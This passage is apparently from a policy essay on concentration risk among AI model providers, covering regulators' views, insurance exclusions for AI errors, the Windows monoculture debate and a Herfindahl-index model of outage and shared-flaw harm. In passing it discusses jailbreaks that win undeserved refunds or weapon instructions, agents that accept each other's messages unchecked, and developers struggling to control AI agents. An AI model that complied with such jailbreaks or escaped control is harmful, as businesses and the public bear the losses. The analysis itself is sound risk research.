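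By November the Bank of England was using broader language. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which developers struggled to control AI agents, and links growing cyber and operational risks to "common technologies and providers". That phrase covers both shared models and shared suppliers, but the Bank's practical advice was about outages. It cited recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's clouds to argue that financial companies should not rely on one supplier of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

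The Bank's survey of 196 financial companies suggests that this advice is hard to follow. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud relationships in the survey, and the three largest suppliers of models through APIs for 54% of relationships of that kind. These figures count relationships, so a bank's main model and one it barely uses are weighted equally. Companies described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

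The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed four separate vulnerabilities in its 2024 report on AI: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risks, and weaknesses in models and data. In 2026 the board has prioritised sound practices for financial companies that adopt AI, as Breeden notes.

### How insurers cover an outage

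Cyber insurance often covers income a business loses when a supplier's systems fail. Some policies cover only failures caused by attacks, while others also cover accidental ones. Insurers usually pay only for a stoppage that lasts longer than a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and only up to a fixed limit.

Most AI outages are too short to qualify, since the median incident in Chu and colleagues' data lasted about an hour. OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 lasted nearly seven hours, so a customer with an eight-hour waiting period would have received nothing. The 10.8 hours of downtime a quarter that Anthropic reported would not qualify either, unless more than eight of those hours came in a single stretch.

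The waiting period leaves small, frequent losses with the client, and the limit caps how much each client can claim. The insurer can then estimate its worst case by adding up the limits of all clients that use the same provider. To do this, it must know which providers each client uses, including those used indirectly through other software.

A long outage at a major provider would still produce many claims at once, and so could errors in a shared model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of an AI error that costs $100,000. On average, the insurer pays $1 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will pay more than $2 million only about once or twice in 1,000 years. If all the errors come from one shared model, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $100 million and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far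 larger reserves.

### Why insurers want to exclude AI errors

In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, which cites the Financial Times. AIG told the Illinois regulator that events leading to claims would probably become more common. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests to costly public mistakes and worries about correlated losses.

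Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has three exclusions for generative AI. The table gives Verisk's paraphrase of them and a summary of Berkley's broader exclusion, both from Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What the insurer would no longer cover |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
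| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Use or development of AI, including failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI |

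Verisk's exclusions mainly affect integrity failures, because a model is more likely to defame or injure someone by giving a bad answer than by giving none. They would make little difference to claims about the refund agent, because a shopper who relies on the wrong returns period loses money, and general liability insurance normally requires an injury or damage to property. The retailer would be more likely to claim under a professional liability policy, which is one of the types Berkley's exclusion applies to. Berkley's wording, "any actual or alleged use" of AI, is broad enough to exclude claims about an outage too.

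Far more is known about which exclusions insurers have asked to use than about which they now use. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use Verisk's exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expects their use to become clearer as clients renew their policies. No leading court case has yet tested the wording. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the exclusions as close to absolute in scope but still easy to avoid because they are not yet standard.

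Little public evidence shows what wrong answers from AI have cost insurers. The consultancy Gallagher counted a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, but patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the lawsuits, and another 10% concerned matters such as privacy. Insurers seem to be responding mainly to possible losses.

Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an insurer that cannot limit an unfamiliar risk may refuse to cover the client at all. Some companies sell the excluded cover separately. The start-up Armilla offers AI insurance with Lloyd's, and Munich Re has its own product, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Until these policies are common, a business may have better cover for a long outage than for a month of bad advice from an AI model.

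### A fault at a provider that never goes down

The table compares a twelve-hour outage with a fault like the Claude routing error of 2025, which made some answers worse for weeks while the service kept running. It assumes the customer is a bank.

| Rule or policy | Provider is down for 12 hours | Some answers are worse for a month |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | The bank reports it if it meets the criteria for a major incident | The bank has to notice it, then decide whether it is an incident at all |
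| UK critical third parties | Covered if the Treasury has designated the provider | Arguable even then, since the service kept running |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Rarely a serious incident | A serious incident only if grave harm follows |
| Model-risk principles | Mostly irrelevant | Each bank has to find the fault in its own tests |
| Cyber insurance | Pays for a covered stoppage that outlasts the waiting period | Probably pays nothing |
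| Liability insurance | Pays only if someone claims against the bank | May pay for claims, unless an AI exclusion applies |

Each shop's loss may also be too small to pursue. Suppose the refund agent misinforms 168 shoppers and the shop honours its mistake at a cost of $40 each. The shop loses $6,720, which may be less than its insurance deductible. If 1,000 shops have the same problem, they lose $6.7 million between them, but none has much reason to investigate.

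Some members of the Bank's consortium want standard reports of AI incidents so that companies can learn from one another's failures. Financial companies are also asking suppliers for contract terms on model updates and audit rights, according to Lewis Silkin. These terms would help when a provider changes a model deliberately, but a provider cannot warn customers about a fault it has not found.

A rule requiring providers to report drops in quality would need an agreed way to measure them, and they are harder to define than downtime. If Claude normally scored 80% on a test, the test would have needed at least 15,600 questions to detect the routing error's effect in its first weeks at two standard deviations. A large provider could run such a test every day, but few banks could, and a regulator would have to decide which questions to include.

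## Can one measure of concentration cover both kinds of failure?

Competition authorities have a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. It can describe the risk from outages or from shared model flaws, but a single value rarely covers both, because an outage and a flaw usually reach different groups of customers and the harm from each can grow at a different rate as more customers are affected.

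### The argument over Windows

Security specialists argued about software concentration in the 2000s, when nearly every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cites a 94% share for Windows in American consumer sales in 2002. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company, but said the paper's seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

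Geer and colleagues argue, as Avižienis and colleagues did a year later, that identical spares protect against random faults but not against a flaw they all share. The Nimda and Slammer worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) had spread by exploiting such flaws in Windows. Because only a mixture of systems limits that damage, Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

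Their distinction between random and shared faults differs from the one between outages and wrong answers, because either kind of fault can cause an outage. A broken machine is a random fault, and a maintenance error that disconnects a whole region is a shared one.

Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, gives a more favourable account of uniformity. He and Ken Birman, both of Cornell University, reported on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to buy desktop computers with virtually identical software. They judge uniformity separately for three kinds of attack:

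- **Configuration attacks** exploit a mistake in how someone set up a system. Uniformity helps, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it down.
- **Technology attacks** exploit a programming or design error in the software itself. Uniformity hurts, because every machine has the same error.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the trust that machines on one network place in each other. Here a mixture of systems hurts, because the attacker can pick the weakest machine and use it to reach the rest.

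All three have rough equivalents in AI services. A refund agent with permission to pay any amount has a configuration problem, which a shop may avoid by buying a well-tested product from specialists. A jailbreak resembles a technology attack. A chain of agents that accept each other's messages without checking them is vulnerable to a trust attack, and using a different model for each agent gives the attacker more ways in.

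The workshop recommended that the Air Force adopt uniform desktops but scramble some low-level details on each machine, such as where each program keeps its data in memory. The program then works normally on every machine, while an attack written for one memory layout usually crashes it on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call uniform software with this kind of automated diversity "a very sensible defense". However, it turns some integrity and confidentiality violations into availability violations, so it does not help a system that must never go down.

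Language models have no close equivalent to memory scrambling, which changes what an attacker faces without changing what the user sees. Two differently trained models differ even in their answers to ordinary questions.

The recommendation also depended on which attacks were most common, and the workshop had no data on that. Its participants believed that configuration mistakes caused most break-ins, and Schneider notes that attackers would turn to the other two kinds once those mistakes were eliminated.

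*Software Monoculture*, published on the website of Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later raised objections to diversity. It argues that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. It adds that two systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potato, and that an attacker may need to break only one of them.

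### A model of market share and harm

The following model is new and deliberately simple. Provider *i* serves a share *sᵢ* of all deployments. Each year, every provider has the same chance *p* of a failure, which hits all its deployments and no other provider's.

If harm is proportional to the number of deployments hit, the expected harm is the failure rate *p* times the sum of the providers' shares. The shares always add up to 1, so the expected harm is *p* whether there are two providers or 200. Only the failure rate matters, so a customer should want the most reliable provider.

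Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the share hit. This is a rough description of customers who could have filled in for one another, like the courier companies whose booking agents fail together. The expected harm becomes

*p* × (*s₁*² + *s₂*² + …) = *pH*

where *H* is the sum of the squared shares, or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten providers with 10% each give an *H* of 0.10. One provider with 80% and four with 5% give 0.65. The concentrated market therefore does 6.5 times as much expected harm at the same failure rate, and its providers must fail 6.5 times less often to break even.

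Some failures reach every provider at once, for example because the providers share a host or because their models have learned the same mistake. If *c* is the yearly chance of such a failure, and a failure that hits every deployment does one unit of harm, the total expected yearly harm becomes *pH* + *c*.

| Yearly rates | Ten equal providers | One with 80%, four with 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
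| *p* = 2%, *c* = 0 | 0.20% | 1.30% | 6.5 |
| *p* = 2%, *c* = 1% | 1.20% | 2.30% | 1.9 |
| *p* = 1%, *c* = 2% | 2.10% | 2.65% | 1.3 |

The percentages show expected harm per year as a fraction of the harm from a failure that hits everyone. With a shared failure rate of 1%, concentration less than doubles the harm. But if providers cannot lower that rate, their own failures must become 6.5 times rarer to match the expected harm with ten equal providers. Making their own failures 1.9 times rarer is enough only if shared failures also become 1.9 times rarer.

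The model assumes that failures are rare and separate, so it ignores the extra harm when two providers happen to fail together. It also treats all failures as equally long, all deployments as equally important and all providers as equally reliable.

Menlo's spending shares give an *H* of about 0.41 for business use of models in 2026, up from 0.29 a year earlier, if all the smaller providers count as one. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) calls a market very concentrated when *H* is above 0.25 (2,500 when shares are written as percentages). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) counts deployments instead of spending and attributes over 80% of them to three providers, which implies an *H* of at least 0.21.

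*H* depends heavily on the unit used to measure each provider's share. In Vercel's figures for July, Anthropic alone adds 0.42 to *H* by spending and 0.09 by tokens.

The model predicts a smaller benefit from a 50% cap than the 2003 report, in which Geer and colleagues expected the cap to "moot monoculture risk". *H* is 0.5 when two systems split the market equally, compared with at least 0.88 when one has 94%, so the cap would have removed a little over 40% of the expected harm. It would do even less for AI providers today. If Anthropic's share fell from 55% to 50% and OpenAI picked up the difference, *H* would fall only from 0.41 to 0.39.

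The model may also explain why customers do not correct the problem themselves. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) notes that anyone who adopts a popular product raises the risk for its existing users and has no incentive to avoid doing so. If harm falls evenly on a provider's customers, then with squared harm a new customer bears only half of the harm its choice adds, and existing customers bear the rest. The post also notes that uniformity can be worth the security risk because compatible products are more useful.

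### How fast harm grows

The square is a choice. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, borrow a family of measures from ecology and warn that "no one unified measure" captures everything about diversity. Each member of the family raises the shares to a different power *a*, adds them up and converts the result into an equivalent number of equally common varieties:

*Nₐ* = (*s₁ᵃ* + *s₂ᵃ* + …)^(1/(1 − *a*))

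When *a* is 0, the formula counts the varieties, and when *a* is 2, it equals 1/*H*. Higher values of *a* give more weight to the largest shares. Neti and colleagues give an example with operating-system shares of 91%, 6% and 3%. For those shares, the formula gives three systems at *a* = 0, about 1.4 as *a* approaches 1, and 1.2 at *a* = 2.

In the model, the power sets how fast harm grows with the share of the market hit, so choosing a measure of concentration also means choosing an assumption about harm. The table applies four powers to the same two markets, assuming that every provider has the same failure rate and that no failures are shared.

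| How harm grows | Ten equal providers | One with 80%, four with 5% | Harm in the concentrated market, relative to the equal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single failure does full harm (power 0) | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to the share hit (power 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the square (power 2) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| With the cube (power 3) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 51 |

The first row applies to an attacker looking for weapon instructions, who has twice as many chances with ten providers as with five. The last row applies to a financial system that could absorb small failures but not a very large one.

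There is little evidence about which power is realistic. In 2020, Geer and colleagues reported a median cost of $77,200 for a security breach at one organisation and $999,500 for a breach involving several, about 13 times as much. These figures show that cost grows faster than the number of organisations only if a typical multi-organisation breach involves fewer than 13.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price a correlated loss from a failure at an AI provider. His point concerns the insurer's costs, which grow faster than the share of clients hit even if each client's loss stays the same. Trout and colleagues imagine a catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs several trillion dollars of GDP, because it starts a slowdown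 and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. That is a worst case, and several of the contributors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in underwriting AI.

Harm may also follow no power at all, as in the ESMA model, which counts only whether an outage crosses a threshold.

### Which rates fit which failures

For outages, *p* can stand for the share of time a provider is down and *c* for the share of time all providers are down together. Suppose a provider is down 0.5% of the time, as Anthropic's API was in September, and a tenth of that downtime comes from causes that affect every provider. If harm grows with the square, outages then do 3.6 times as much harm in the concentrated market as in the equal one. A tenth is probably too high. Even when three rivals had trouble at once on 3 September 2026, the evidence for a common cause covered only two of them. For unrelated shops answering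 refund questions, harm is proportional, so outages do the same harm in both markets.

Bad updates have a *c* close to zero, because each documented one stayed inside one company. They also break the assumption that a failure hits all of a provider's deployments. At its worst, Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests to one model. If a provider with 80% of the market exposes only 16% of its deployments to a fault, the fault hits 12.8% of the market, and the squared harm is 0.016 instead of 0.64. In the model, if all providers in a market dominated by such a provider release changes gradually, faulty updates do about a sixth as much harm there as in a market of ten equal providers that each release them to everyone. This result depends on someone noticing the fault before it spreads, and Anthropic took weeks to notice its error.

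Flaws that models learn in training probably have a high *c*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. When the agents received adversarial information, the market's tracking error (how far results stray from a benchmark) was five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise.

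The paper concludes that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures, which is consistent with research on language models' shared mistakes. The paper leaves open whether the same pattern holds outside finance. If it does, the third row of the first table is more accurate for shared flaws than the first row, and splitting up a dominant provider would remove only about a fifth of the harm.

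Jailbreaks need a different *p* because attackers choose their targets. In 2020, Geer and colleagues cited a formal model in which rational criminals would not write malware for Macs until Macs had at least a sixth of the market. If each provider's chance of being successfully attacked is proportional to its market share, and the harm from an attack is too, total expected harm is a multiple of *H*. If harm instead grows with the square of the share, the total is a multiple of the sum of the cubed shares. Attackers' preference for large targets raises the power by one in both cases, so concentration matters even when customers are unconnected.

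Attackers' preference for the most widely used systems is probably weaker for AI models than it was for operating systems. A criminal had to write separate software for the Mac, while someone with a jailbreak can paste it into a small provider's chat window in seconds.

A large provider can also be harder to break, and Geer and colleagues worked out how much this helps. A small company that blocks 75% of attacks and faces one attack is better off with a large provider that blocks 99.9%, as long as the provider faces no more than 287 attacks in the same period. Beyond that, the provider's chance of blocking every attack falls below 75%. If the small company faces two attacks, the limit rises to 575, and if it faces none, it is better off not moving.

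The calculation assumes that one successful attack on the provider harms all its customers, which is plausible for a universal jailbreak but too pessimistic for most other attacks. It also treats the 99.9% as fixed, although a provider can patch a jailbreak it knows about.

The 2020 article offers some evidence that size slows repairs. In a sample of 300 enterprises, those with more than 5,000 employees took 157 days longer to fix three-quarters of the vulnerabilities that nobody had yet exploited than those with up to 500 employees did. But those enterprises were fixing software on their own machines, so the figures are probably a better guide to how slowly large customers would replace a flawed open-weight model than to how slowly a provider would repair its own model.

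### Concentrated models and concentrated hosts

A market can concentrate on one model without concentrating on one host, and vice versa. In three years, the workplace messaging service Slack has tried three of the four possible combinations of one or several models with one or several hosts.

Slack first ran Anthropic's models on Amazon's SageMaker, in several regions of the same cloud. In 2024 it moved to another Amazon service, Bedrock, and later gave every AI feature a list of fallback models there. If the main model became slow, returned errors or drew worse customer feedback, the software switched to the next one on the list. Slack's engineers realised that they were still exposed to an outage across Amazon's entire cloud, and by early 2026 they had added Google's cloud.

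The fourth combination is one model on many hosts. Claude Fable 5 was an example in June 2026, when its suspension affected customers on every host.

The table shows each combination's expected harm in an invented market, where "several" means four with equal shares. Each host fails at a yearly rate of 2% and each model at 1%, harm grows with the square of the share hit, and no failures are common to all hosts or all models. Expected harm is therefore 2% times the *H* of the hosts plus 1% times the *H* of the models.

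| Combination | Real example | *H* of hosts | *H* of models | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one host | Slack with Anthropic's models on SageMaker | 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
| One model, several hosts | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Several models, one host | Slack with fallback models on Bedrock | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25% |
| Several models, several hosts | Slack since early 2026 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75% |

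A measure based on model developers' market shares would give the first two rows the same score, although expected harm is twice as high in the first. If model failures were the more frequent kind, expected harm would be higher in the second row than in the third.

Like other kinds of failover, Slack's automatic switch mainly monitors error codes and slow replies. Customer feedback would also show a decline in quality, but probably later. Slack reports benefits unrelated to failures, including a gain of about 10% on its quality measures for complex reasoning tasks, because it can match each feature to the best model for it. But its engineers have to handle two clouds' error codes, billing systems and faults.

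The two layers are less separate than the formula implies. A problem at one host can affect two rival models, as probably happened on 3 September, and a fault in a provider's servers can cause bad answers, as the routing error did.

### One verdict, two, or one for each layer

Some authors treat concentration as a single problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) lists systematic bias, outages and exploited vulnerabilities together, and argues that each would hit every firm that relies on a widely used model "simultaneously". That is true of an outage, but firms notice bad updates and biases more gradually, if at all.

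A single assessment of both kinds of failure needs a common unit, such as the money insurers already use, but the failures don't have to behave alike. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* treats a faulty update, a security hole in the serving software and a regulator's withdrawal of a model as the same kind of event for an insurer, since each affects every client that uses the model.

A single shop can compare the two kinds of failure well enough in money. Suppose a retailer can move its refund agent from a small provider that is down 0.5% of the time to a dominant one that is down 0.25%. At 50 questions an hour, the agent would leave 270 fewer questions unanswered each quarter. If each unanswered question costs $2 in staff time, the move saves $540. But if the dominant provider also attracts more jailbreaks, the shop might pay 20 more undeserved refunds a quarter. At an average of $40,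 those refunds would cost $800 and the shop should stay, but at $25 they would cost $500 and it should move.

The conclusion changes at $27 a refund, so two shops with the same provider and the same risks can reach opposite conclusions if their refunds differ. Adding up the results for all shops would give a total that depends on which shops were included. A total of businesses' gains and losses would also leave out people such as the creditworthy borrowers whom every lender refuses.

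*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) supports assessing the two kinds of failure separately. It lists correlated behaviour by agents as one systemic risk and dependence on a few cloud and model providers as another. Its examples of correlated behaviour include agents from different firms that settle on similar strategies without collaborating, and content-monitoring systems that converge on the same wrong view of what free speech allows. These could happen without a dominant provider, so a measure of provider concentration would miss them.

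The case for judging outages and shared flaws separately weakens when one kind of failure turns into the other. A regulator that judged only uptime would welcome a change that made a model faster even if its answers got worse, and one that judged only answers would welcome every withdrawal of a flawed model. Memory scrambling on the Air Force's desktops would count as a success for integrity and a loss for availability. Two regulators would have to agree on how to weigh one kind of harm against the other, so they would again need a common unit.

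The remaining option is to measure concentration separately at each layer, using the shares at the layer where a failure starts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes four levels of systemic risk from AI: a single model that many services use, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts or banks. These levels match how failures spread better than a division into two kinds, and the table of models and hosts shows why. If hosts fail more often than models, a market with one host needs a second host before it needs a second model.

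This approach needs information that is hard to get. Hosts' market shares are mostly private, and no market share figures exist for groups of models that fail together. Identifying those groups would require testing the models against each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends auditing the whole population of models in this way, as well as testing each one.

Even within a single layer, concentration can increase one harm and reduce another. Jailbreaks that obtain undeserved refunds and jailbreaks that obtain weapon instructions exploit the same layer, and both are integrity failures. If attackers prefer large targets, refund fraud does at least 6.5 times as much harm in the market with one dominant model as in the market with ten equal ones. But the market with ten equal models is twice as dangerous when an attacker seeking weapon instructions tries every model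 and needs only one to comply.
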